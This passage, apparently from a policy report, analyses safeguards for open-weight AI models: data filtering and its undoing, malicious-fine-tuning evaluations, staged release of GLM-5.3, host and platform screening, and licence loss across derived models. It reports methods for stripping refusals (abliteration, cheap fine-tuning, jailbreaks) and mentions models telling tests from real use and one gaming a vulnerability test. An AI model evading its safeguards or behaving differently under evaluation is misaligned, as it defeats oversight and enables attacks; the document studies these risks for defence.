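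After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, which took 28.9 H100-hours, the average correlation between Evo 2's mutation rankings and laboratory results rose from 0.034 to 0.164. That is close to the result for ESM 2, a protein model trained without such a filter. But Wei and colleagues found that Evo 2 had part of this ability before fine-tuning. A linear probe, the kind of simple calculation described earlier for output filters, reached about 0.15 to 0.16 when trained on the unmodified model's activations. The same kind of probe reached roughly 0.10 on a Llama model trained on ordinary text instead of genetic sequences, so the probe's own training data must account for much of the score.

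A correlation of 0.164 is also low in absolute terms. Wei and colleagues call the model's abilities limited and not readily exploitable for malicious purposes. Their experiments show that someone can cheaply undo much of the filtering, but they don't show that the resulting model is dangerous. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that filtering slows or deters attackers instead of blocking them, and warns that AI coding agents could do some of the work of undoing it.

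### The same model, written differently

In October 2026 researchers questioned whether filtering was the reason the *Deep Ignorance* models had been slow to relearn. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that part of the advantage came from the way the weights happened to be written. (Domenic Rosati also led the work on RepNoise.)

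Two models with different weights can give exactly the same answers until someone trains them, and then change at different speeds. For example, a tiny model might multiply its input by two weights. Whether these are 2 and 3 or 1 and 6, it multiplies the input by 6. But if training raises the first weight by 0.1, the multiplier becomes 6.3 in the first case and 6.6 in the second.

If a developer removes all the hazardous data from training, the finished weights can have zero mutual information with it, meaning they reveal nothing about it. Rosati and colleagues prove that this alone cannot guarantee slow relearning. In their simplest example, the right answer is always the same as the input, which is either 1 or −1. The model multiplies the input by a weight of 0, so its output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. A single training step can change the weight to 1, which makes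 every answer correct.

The researchers then fine-tuned the unfiltered and the most strictly filtered *Deep Ignorance* models on WMDP biology questions. They compared the published weights with equivalent weights that give the same answers before fine-tuning. Each figure below is the average percentage of correct answers over three runs of 293 steps, with the standard deviation. The held-out column covers 100 questions that the models did not train on.

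| Model | Training questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as published | 68.9 ± 1.8 | 60.0 ± 2.2 |
| Filtered, as published | 58.5 ± 5.0 | 45.3 ± 4.1 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3 ± 4.4 | 54.0 ± 5.0 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5 ± 7.6 | 42.7 ± 5.4 |

The rewritten filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one on the training questions. On the held-out questions, which are better evidence of knowledge, the gap only narrowed from 14.7 to 6 points. The test has just 100 questions, so a 6-point gap is six questions, and the sampling error on each score is about 5 points. We can't tell from this experiment whether filtering still provides a small advantage or none.

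Rosati and colleagues write that the original resistance was simply an artefact of how the weights were written. This goes further than their results, and elsewhere they limit the conclusion to their own runs and training budget. Their attack used 293 steps on multiple-choice questions, whereas the original attack by O'Brien and colleagues used up to 10,000 steps on scientific text. Training on the questions could teach a model shortcuts for answering them. The published filtered model's held-out score of 45.3 per cent is almost exactly what O'Brien and colleagues got by choosing the longest answer.

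After its weights were rewritten, the unfiltered model scored slightly lower on the held-out questions than the published filtered model, although it had been trained on all the hazardous documents. A tester who saw only this result could mistake the model for one that had never been trained on them. Slow recovery under one attack is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had warned that other attacks might recover more knowledge than theirs did. A developer who claims that a filter is durable now has to show that it also holds when an attacker rewrites the weights.

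### Giving the model what it lacks

An attacker may be able to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of retraining a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues used another language model to help write 1,000 biology questions, each based on the summary of a scientific paper. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the summary, as did the unfiltered model. A model connected to a search engine could find such material itself. The protein researchers expect a similar weakness in protein models that look up related sequences while running.

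Circuit breaking helps here because it interferes with the model's use of hazardous text, whatever its source. Models with both data filtering and circuit breaking resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer. But none of the defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and supplied the text, and anyone who downloads the weights can do both.

O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model may contribute little. This is convincing when the document contains a plain answer, but less so when the user doesn't understand it or needs to combine twenty documents, because language models are good at explaining and combining texts. Filtering offers more protection the harder the missing material is to find.

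### Keeping the knowledge in a separate part

Filtering also takes the knowledge away from legitimate users. A vaccine researcher may need a model that understands viruses, but training one model with the virology data and another without it roughly doubles the cost. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) proposes training a single model with removable parts. Its method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds small modules to the network and controls which modules each kind of training text can change. Virology text, for example, would mainly change the virology module. Deleting that module after training removes most of what the model learned from the text.

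For the book model, the developer could direct everything about endings into one module. It could then release the weights to the public without that module, and offer the complete model through its own service to critics and editors who need to discuss how a plot ends.

The researchers tested GRAM on invented stories and on realistic data about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module gave results close to those of training on filtered data. Larger models lost more of the removed ability, as they did for proteins, and their other abilities changed little. GRAM needed one training run to offer five different combinations of abilities, where filtering would need five, so it used a fifth of the training compute.

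A model without its module approximates a filtered one, so it probably has the same weaknesses. An attacker could still fine-tune it on the missing subject or put the material in the prompt. The developer also has to keep the withheld module from leaking, since anyone who obtained it could add it back to the published model without any training.

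## What can a developer test and hold back before release?

Nobody has shown that tamper-resistant training or data filtering will stop a determined attacker. Developers who plan to publish weights therefore need to find out beforehand what such an attacker could do with them. They can then publish the weights, offer the model only through their own service for a while, or keep the weights private permanently.

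### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Worst-case testing means measuring what a model can do after its developer has fine-tuned it for misuse. To test the book model this way, its developer would fine-tune it on a few hundred endings and then ask it to name the murderers in other novels. Counting how often the original version refuses would give little idea of what someone could get from a retrained copy.

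OpenAI ran such a test before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, training the model on dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues call this method malicious fine-tuning. The model could browse the web during the biology tasks. The cybersecurity tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text.

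The researchers then compared the modified models with closed and open-weight ones. The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High" in both domains under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to the public, but it did not substantially advance them. Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to the decision to release the model.

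The comparison with o3 shows whether the model, at its worst, reaches a level that OpenAI considers dangerous. The comparison with open-weight models shows whether people could already do as much with another model they can download. A model can pass one test and fail the other. For example, the fifth open-weight model to reach a dangerous level is still dangerous, even though it adds little to what is already available.

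The gpt-oss result is about 2025 models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, reports in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, is about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Open-weight models are now much more capable than the gpt-oss models OpenAI tested, so a developer can't use the gpt-oss result to argue that a current model is safe.

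A worst-case test also depends on the testers' skill as attackers. If they fail to make the model dangerous, a team with better training tasks might still succeed. Fine-tuning is only one of eight kinds of tampering that Tse and colleagues want developers to consider. Others include merging the model with another and training a second model to imitate it. Tse and colleagues also warn that leading models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes any result harder to trust.

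Some tests exaggerate what a model can do. The security firm Irregular tested whether the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could find flaws that someone had deliberately added to open-source code. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Remembering the original code can help a model notice what has changed, but it won't help the model find a flaw that has been there from the start.

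Thinking Machines Lab ran a milder worst-case test than OpenAI's on its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, which it released in 2026. It fine-tuned them to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The modified versions were no more capable than existing open-weight models. This test simulates a hobbyist who removes the refusals, while OpenAI's simulates a team that also teaches the model new skills. The milder test seems adequate for a model well behind the leading ones, as long as others have already published a better one.

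Thinking Machines Lab also gave four outside organisations early access. One of them, FAR.AI, tested for dangerous capabilities in the same fields. Outside testers are useful because a company testing its own model usually hopes to release it.

### Harm compared with what?

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds to what people could already do:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

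Suppose three models that name the murderer in any detective novel are already free to download. Releasing a fourth would spoil very few additional endings, though the same model would have spoiled many if it had been released first.

The second term is hard to estimate because it depends on what attackers can use. A closed model may be able to build a cyberattack, but if its developer offers it only to vetted customers and monitors their requests, most attackers can't use it that way. Comparing a new open-weight model with that closed model would understate the marginal risk.

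Developers and governments closely track how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3, released later, was about four months behind, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Epoch AI, using its own index of cyber capabilities, puts the model six to seven months behind, as Barry writes in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

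| Measured by | Open-weight model | What the test covered | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 | 70 separate cyber tasks | About 4 |
| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | About 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Several cyber benchmarks combined | About 4 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 |

The longer gap in the UK institute's results comes from exercises such as a 32-step attack on an imitation company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute considers this weaker evidence because it had few such exercises. It also thinks its tests may slightly underestimate open-weight models because it didn't tune the models for the tasks. Epoch AI used different tests, so its higher figure doesn't mean that the gap has widened again.

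These gaps show roughly how long a capability stays out of general circulation when closed developers restrict it. To estimate the marginal risk of a new open-weight model, the developer also has to compare it with other models that people can download, and the result can depend heavily on the benchmark. In Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3*, the model scored 84.5 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 83.3. On ExploitGym, where the model has to turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 of 869 tasks within the longer time limit, compared with 70 for Kimi K3. A developer who published only the CyberGym comparison could call the marginal risk negligible, even though the ExploitGym results suggest that GLM-5.3 can complete nearly twice as many tasks as another leading open-weight model at the step that matters most to an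 attacker.

### Small increases accumulate

A developer who judges each release by its marginal risk can approve every release while the total risk keeps growing. Suppose developers accept any release that raises the existing risk by no more than 10 per cent. After eight releases that each add the full 10 per cent, the risk is about 2.1 times the original (1.1⁸), although every developer followed the rule. Tse and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend should change their threshold for release.

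Thinking Machines Lab justified publishing Inkling partly by saying that comparable or stronger models were already available. If that is right, Inkling added almost no risk, and a hundred more models like it wouldn't add much either. Risk accumulates when models go even slightly beyond what is available, because each one becomes part of the baseline for the next.

One remedy is to compare every new model with a fixed baseline, such as the models available for download a year earlier. But if several dangerous models are already public, stopping the next one prevents little harm, and its developer can reasonably object to being held responsible for the others. A fixed baseline therefore makes more sense for a government or industry body that can influence all developers. A single company can still set an absolute limit, as OpenAI in effect did by comparing gpt-oss with a model it had rated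 below High.

### Release zones and release stages

In a framework published in November 2026, Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider four things together: where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do at its worst, and how well society can withstand the resulting harm. They give no formula for combining these. Publishing weights makes it harder to control where the model runs and who misuses it, so they argue that a capability should count as dangerous at a lower level in an open-weight model than in a closed one.

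The developer then assigns the model to a zone.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if people remove the refusals or fine-tune the model for misuse | Publishes the full weights with documentation, and watches for reports of problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take protective measures | Restricts or stages access, for example by admitting vetted researchers or offering an API |
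| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again |

The green zone sets a demanding standard, because the developer has to accept the risk from the worst modified copies as well as from the published model. A yellow model is tolerable only because access to it is restricted, and publishing the weights removes that restriction. The developer should therefore publish the weights only after something has moved the model into the green zone. Waiting alone does not do this, but further tests might show that the model is less dangerous than the developer feared, or people might repair the systems it could attack.

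Thinking Machines Lab's July 2026 plan is more specific about what each stage should accomplish. Selected defenders first use the model through a hosted service to find and repair weaknesses. Vetted defenders can also fine-tune it on the company's servers to build their own protective tools, and vetted safety researchers can inspect its weights and internal activity. The public then gets monitored access, so the company can see how people try to misuse the model before giving up control of it. Thinking Machines Lab has a commercial interest in that stage because it sells a hosted fine-tuning service called Tinker.

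The company may stop at any stage of the plan if the evidence is bad, so it may never publish the weights. But it has not yet decided what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, or how to measure whether defenders are ready, so two developers could follow the same plan with the same model and make opposite decisions.

### Two weeks with GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the weights would be held back for two weeks while Z.ai tested and strengthened its controls. In the meantime, customers could use the model through Z.ai's API and coding products, and selected security partners could test it in controlled environments. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding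 gains accelerate* adds that Z.ai initially limited the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to these partners and verified users, under a programme called "trusted access".

The company had good reason to test the model again. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its improvements come from further training. Z.ai writes in the *GLM-5.3* model card that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" during this training. GLM-5.3 completed 105 ExploitGym tasks within the shorter time limit, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. A developer that relied on its safety tests of GLM-5.2 would have missed this increase. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the relevant tests whenever post-training changes materially.

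Z.ai also said it had added systems to screen risky requests, systems to monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks (*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). Of these protections, only the training carried over when Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. People who ran their own copies also no longer needed trusted access to use the sensitive functions.

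*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. A developer can enforce a registration requirement for as long as it keeps the weights private.

The licence for GLM-5.3 provides for a security review of very large hosts. This gives Z.ai some influence over companies that offer the model to many customers, but a criminal with a private copy can ignore the licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* mentions an MIT licence, which would impose no such review. However, it may refer to a different model, because the one it describes has 320 billion parameters, while Z.ai's model card lists 753 billion for GLM-5.3.

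In early September, Hugging Face listed about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 over the previous month, along with 37 compressed versions and 3 fine-tuned ones. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up about 750 gigabytes, far more than the memory of an ordinary home computer. This keeps casual users from running the full model themselves, but it is a much smaller obstacle for a criminal group that can rent a server.

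### Responsible staging or missing safeguards?

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and, Kumari reports, described it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released by then. The assessment put it four months behind US models, but some of those were available only to vetted users. GLM-5.3 therefore made more practical difference than the four-month gap suggests, because anyone could download it, including attackers who might have had no way to use the closed models ahead of it.

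Anthropic followed on 29 September with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). In tests on the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript, GLM-5.3 produced complete working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model with restricted access, succeeded in 56. The difference is too small to show that either model is better. On another set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 per cent of cases, and GLM-5.2 in none.

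Anthropic also measured how much work the human had to do. One of its researchers gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, and the model combined the flaws into a working attack. This took 20 minutes of the researcher's attention, eight hours of computing and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. The experiment shows how much time an expert could save, but not that a novice could do the same, because the researcher knew what to ask for and how to judge the result.

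GLM-5.3 also falls between earlier open-weight models and the best closed ones in other tests. In October, Irregular reported that the published version had refused none of its tasks and had completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

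Fasano and colleagues conclude that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards. They got past its refusals in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests, depending on the technique. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The 100 per cent figure comes from an abliterated copy that Anthropic made. On two of three sets of harmful requests, abliteration cut the refusal rate from over 90 per cent to about 3 and 2 per cent, and the model's scientific ability stayed broadly the same. Other developers published their own modified versions within days of the launch.

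These figures support two different criticisms. The 64 per cent result required no change to the weights, so it suggests that Z.ai's refusal training was weak even by the standards of a hosted model. The 100 per cent result required editing the weights, which nobody outside Anthropic can do to Claude. That result counts against publishing the weights of any model this capable, and better refusal training would probably not have changed that.

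Tse and colleagues present the same release as a practical example of staging. A researcher at Concordia AI had already said in August that, to their knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying the release of weights. The delay seems to be a real change in practice, and Anthropic's results don't contradict that.

By Tse and colleagues' standard, though, GLM-5.3 belonged in the green zone only if a copy without refusals posed an acceptable risk. They give the release as an example but don't assign it to a zone. A convincing defence of the release would have to report what such a copy can do and explain why that was acceptable. The order of the stages can't establish either point. Given the evidence from Anthropic and CAISI, it is hard to see how GLM-5.3 met the standard for cybersecurity, unless the benefit to defenders was very large.

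All the parties have something to gain. Z.ai made the model and helped Concordia AI write the framework that praises its release. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its closed models become more attractive if customers or governments distrust open-weight ones. CAISI belongs to the US government, which has an interest in how American models compare with Chinese ones. However, CAISI, Anthropic and Irregular all reached similar conclusions about the model's capabilities.

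The companies that signed the July 2026 letter in defence of open weights had interests too. Google and Microsoft, for example, rent out computers that can run open-weight models. Anthropic's own tests give some support to the signatories' argument about defenders. Its researchers used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown flaws in a browser and reported them to the browser's maintainers. But they did this after the model's release, and Z.ai could have given the same researchers access without publishing the weights.

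### What a delay can buy

Keeping the weights private for a while gives defenders time to use the model before attackers can use it freely. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The first downloadable model of similar ability, GLM-5.3, became available roughly four to five months after the announcement.

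Z.ai's delay of two weeks was much shorter, and its own figures suggest it was too short. At launch, the company said that its tests with Chinese security teams had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Only 53 were public, and the rest remained confidential while Z.ai notified the projects. At a hypothetical rate of 100 repairs a week, the projects' maintainers would need about 24 weeks to fix the confidential ones.

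A repair also protects only the people who install it. The cheap attack in Anthropic's experiment used flaws that were already public, which attackers can still exploit on computers that nobody has updated. The delay would have to be long enough to find the flaws, repair them and distribute the updates. Software companies can do this in weeks or months, at least for products that update automatically. In biology, the equivalent might be developing a vaccine, and a short delay would make little difference.

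The developer can also use the delay to run slow tests and see how people try to misuse the hosted version, then cancel the release of the weights if the results are bad. Two more weeks of refusal training is a poorer use of the time, given how quickly people remove refusals. A delay can't stop another developer from publishing an equally capable model in the meantime.

For this reason, some people think holding models back is a waste of effort. A commentary in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments concentrate on improving cybersecurity. But better cybersecurity takes time to put in place. Even if attackers will eventually get a capability, delaying them by a few months is useful to the extent that defenders use the time to prepare.

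### Leaving out a capability

A developer could also publish a model without its most dangerous skill. Z.ai might have been able to do this with GLM-5.3. Axios reports that the company specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks, although Z.ai's model card describes its cyber capability as "emergent". Thinking Machines Lab suspects that some dangerous capabilities appear only if a developer trains for them, and criticises treating results on simulated cyberattacks as just another score to improve.

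If so, Z.ai could have published a version without the cyber training and offered the full model to vetted defenders through its own service. To add the missing skill, an attacker would have needed suitable practice tasks and enough computing power to repeat that training. Anyone with those resources could already have tried this with GLM-5.2, which has the same base model and had been available for download since June.

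This would work less well if most of the cyber skill came from ordinary programming practice, since a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs may also be good at exploiting them. Z.ai could test this by training one version with the cyber tasks and one without, then running both on the same exploitation benchmarks. If the scores differed greatly, Z.ai could publish a strong programming model and keep much of the attacking ability on its own servers.

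## What can hosts and download platforms still screen?

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can't make anyone keep a filter running. But many people still rely on a host to run the model, a fine-tuning service to adapt it, or a platform such as Hugging Face to supply the files. Each of these companies can turn away a customer or delete a file, though some see far more of how people use the model than others do.

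### Hosts that run the model

A host receives every question and produces every answer, so it can screen an open-weight model as thoroughly as the developer of a closed one. It can run a guard model on each exchange, keep a record for each account and close the accounts of customers who break its rules. The records also help it notice misuse that a customer spreads over many messages. By contrast, Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, points out in CTC Sentinel (2026) that a model stripped of its safeguards and run on private hardware has no account, logging, content filter or provider who could withdraw access.

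A host that can screen outputs may choose not to. *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, SC Media's summary of a TechCrunch report, describes a company that sells access to open-weight models with their refusals removed, including a modified GLM-5.3. Customers can add their own moderation layer. The company says it is working on preventing violence, but it has not introduced robust identity checks. Its co-founder argues that defenders need to reproduce what attackers do.

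Venice.ai sells uncensored models alongside mainstream ones. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), Venice.ai commissioned one of its uncensored models from an independent developer, and other people then put 73 repackaged copies on Hugging Face. A commercial host can therefore add to the supply of downloadable models as well as serve existing ones.

Both companies advertise the absence of refusals, so they are weak evidence about hosts in general. But a host that relies only on the model's own safety training may not do much better. Hadley writes that when the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI tested the hosted version of Kimi K3, its guardrails did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits.

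Hugging Face is itself a host, because its Spaces feature lets people run other users' models in a web browser. In July 2026, the watchdog AI Forensics gave nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and asked each to undress her. *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that seven did so. AI Forensics also reviewed nearly 500 Spaces and found evidence of output moderation in 3 per cent. None moderated the prompts or images that users supplied.

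To learn what people ask for, AI Forensics set up its own Hugging Face Spaces without advertising them as sexual. Of the requests received, 73 per cent were sexual, and 83 per cent of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Hugging Face prohibits sexual content created without the subject's explicit consent.

Hugging Face reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible. Senator Margaret Wood Hassan asked the company what it had tried, in a letter that the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published. A single filter for all Spaces may well be difficult because different people build them in different ways. Testing each Space is a smaller job. In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically checks whether a Space can produce such images, and ran it on Hugging Face. The prototype shows that such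 testing is feasible, but the platform would have to repeat the test because an owner could change a Space after it passes.

### Fine-tuning on a company's servers

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting downloads closes one route to weakening a model's safeguards but leaves the more fundamental vulnerability untouched, because customers can also weaken them through a hosted fine-tuning service. Gomes bases this objection on 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues, who compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API with ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. OpenAI had never published that model's weights.

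The experiment shows that keeping the weights private is not enough. But a hosted service can monitor its customers, refuse their requests and revoke their access. It has the training examples, the finished model and every later exchange with that model. If someone discovers a new attack, the service can check all the models it has already fine-tuned, which it can't do with copies on people's own computers.

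Screening the training examples is the weakest of these checks. Harmless examples can also make a model refuse less often, so a dataset may contain nothing to flag, and an attacker can disguise harmful examples. It is more reliable to test the model on the same forbidden requests before and after fine-tuning. Suppose the book model refuses 95 of 100 requests for endings before a bookshop's fine-tuning and 60 afterwards. The service could decline to run the new version, or run it only behind a strict output filter, which the fine-tuning doesn't change.

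This reply to Gomes is strongest for closed models, whose customers have nowhere else to fine-tune them. A service that refuses to fine-tune an open-weight model only makes the customer find another way. Hadley cites someone who cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter open model to about 1 per cent with a single graphics card and less than $200. A service also loses control of a fine-tuned model if it lets customers download the weights. For open-weight models, then, screening by fine-tuning services mostly stops people who lack the skill or patience to do the work themselves, and catches accidents by honest customers.

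### What Hugging Face checks

A download platform sees much less than a host. It knows who uploaded a model, what the files contain and how often people download them, but it doesn't see the conversations people have with the model on their own computers.

ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page that tracks the company's rules, quotes the version in force in August 2026. That version makes users responsible for taking "appropriate steps", before they upload anything, to minimise the risk that it could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Hugging Face can remove content, disable access to it, and suspend or close accounts. It also reserves the right to moderate other kinds of content as machine learning advances.

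Hugging Face has files checked before people download them. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes in *Hugging Face* that a partner company, Protect AI, scans models for malicious code and that users can see the results. These scans protect the downloader's computer, but a model without refusals can pass them because its file need not contain malicious code.

Hugging Face sometimes removes models because of their intended use. In November 2026 it took down one marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. He counts more than 6,500 models on the platform in July with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards.

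Those tags would make such models easy to find, but removing every model with a certain tag would mainly lead uploaders to leave the tag out. A platform could instead test how models behave, much as AI Forensics tested apps. With more than two million repositories, it would have to choose which models to test first. It might check the labels on every upload, run a short set of requests on the most downloaded models, and have staff examine the worst results. This tiered process would screen models instead of answers. The platform could then label a model, restrict it to verified users or remove it.

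Removing a model is less effective once others have copied it. Between January 2024 and March 2026, 10a Labs identified 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed (quantized) copies, which store each weight with fewer digits to save memory. Other people made roughly 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models. If Hugging Face had deleted all 192, most of those copies would have stayed online.

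Three accounts made 52 per cent of the compressed copies, whereas 61 per cent of the producers had published only one uncensored model each. 10a Labs therefore regards the accounts that repackage models as the main bottleneck in the supply. But one of the three holds more than 26,000 models, and closing it would mostly remove ordinary ones. Another, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says its models persist in further copies elsewhere. The research also doesn't show how quickly other accounts would start making the copies instead.

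Uncensored models are also available outside Hugging Face. Of the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found using or recommending uncensored models, 43 per cent mentioned Ollama, another registry, in their instructions, and 14 per cent mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. A language model sorted all these repositories and no human checked its accuracy, so the counts are approximate.

### Use restrictions and how they disappear

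Developers can forbid harmful uses in a licence, but for the most popular models they usually don't. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that 61.4 per cent of the top 500 models have permissive open-source licences, which in their standard form can't prohibit particular fields of use. Another 17.8 per cent have custom licences with acceptable-use rules, and Google's Gemma models, which make up 3.4 per cent, have a separate use policy.

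When a model has a restriction, later versions often lose it. If a bookshop fine-tunes the book model and a hobbyist compresses the bookshop's version, the hobbyist's copy is two derivation steps from the original. The software transfers the weights at each step, but someone has to restate the licence by hand. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often people do so. They collected the records of 2,142,823 public repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified 1,033,781 links between a model and its parent. They traced 1,916 original models with ethical-use restrictions to 133,812 descendants, up to ten steps away.

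Visible evidence of the restrictions had a half-life of 1.31 steps. The fitted curve is

share remaining after h steps = 0.5^(h / 1.31)

This gives about 20 per cent after three steps and 2.5 per cent after seven. Xu and colleagues also asked more broadly whether public records are good enough to tell if any restriction applies. The records were good enough for only 38 per cent of models one step from the original. That share was sometimes above half at two to four steps, then fell to 26 per cent at six and 9 per cent at seven. Xu and colleagues call seven steps the "governance horizon" because at least 80 per cent of models at that depth lack enough public evidence for a decision.

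Other audits find the same kind of loss. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) reports that half of the models derived directly from Gemma lose their licence information. Restrictions on data can disappear too. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) follows 87,639 chains from a dataset through a model to an application, all with known licences, and finds that 37.5 per cent drop at least one category of obligation.

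Software packages retain licence restrictions better than models do because each package lists its dependencies in a form that computers can read. Xu and colleagues found that in PyPI, the main collection of Python packages, licence restrictiveness fell over the first two steps and then levelled off. This suggests that models lose restrictions because of the way people record model ancestry, and that a platform could reduce the loss.

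The researchers simulated some rules that Hugging Face might adopt, including one under which models with no licence information would inherit their parents' terms. The horizon stayed at seven steps when the platform applied this rule to fewer than half of the unlabelled models. When it applied the rule to 75 per cent of them, the horizon ranged from seven steps to more than thirty, depending on which models were included. Many unlabelled models have nothing to inherit because none of their ancestors has known terms.

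Another rule would require a declaration for every model and treat a model as restricted if its ancestry did not determine its status. With 75 per cent enforcement, this rule moved the average horizon to 19.8 steps. Part of the improvement comes from labelling unknown models as restricted, which gives them a clear status without establishing what their original developers wanted. Uploaders could also make false declarations.

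Xu and colleagues studied one platform at one moment, and they measured whether people can find a restriction, not whether it is legally binding. Even a visible restriction can be hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly forbade it.

### Tracing ancestry from the weights

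If the records are missing or false, a platform can compare the weights themselves. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derived model stays much closer to its parent than to an unrelated model. One way to measure closeness is the cosine similarity of two lists of numbers, a and b:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. If fine-tuning changes a tiny model's weights from 3 and 4 to 3.1 and 3.9, the cosine similarity between the old and new weights is above 0.999. The similarity between the original model and an unrelated one with the weights 4 and −3 is 0.

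A similarity score between two models is hard to interpret without scores for unrelated models. *modelDNA* (2026) describes a dispute over Huawei's Pangu model, in which people argued for days about a similarity of 0.927 until someone compared it with the scores of unrelated models. That figure would be strong evidence of copying if unrelated pairs scored about 0.3, but not if they often scored 0.9. The modelDNA tool reports these background scores with every result. It reads samples of the weights over the internet, so a platform could use it without downloading whole models or running them on graphics cards. The strongest conclusion it reports is that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from another model.

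Evidence of a model's origin survives ordinary compression well. In *Who Built This Model?* (2026), the score for a shared origin stayed between 0.999 and 1.000 after the researchers compressed one of Alibaba's Qwen models or zeroed up to 30 per cent of its weights. *Witness Overlap* (2026) presents a method for telling which of two related models came first by comparing both with other members of their family. After compression, the method correctly identified the original model in each of three complete families and the direction of all 37 parent–child links.

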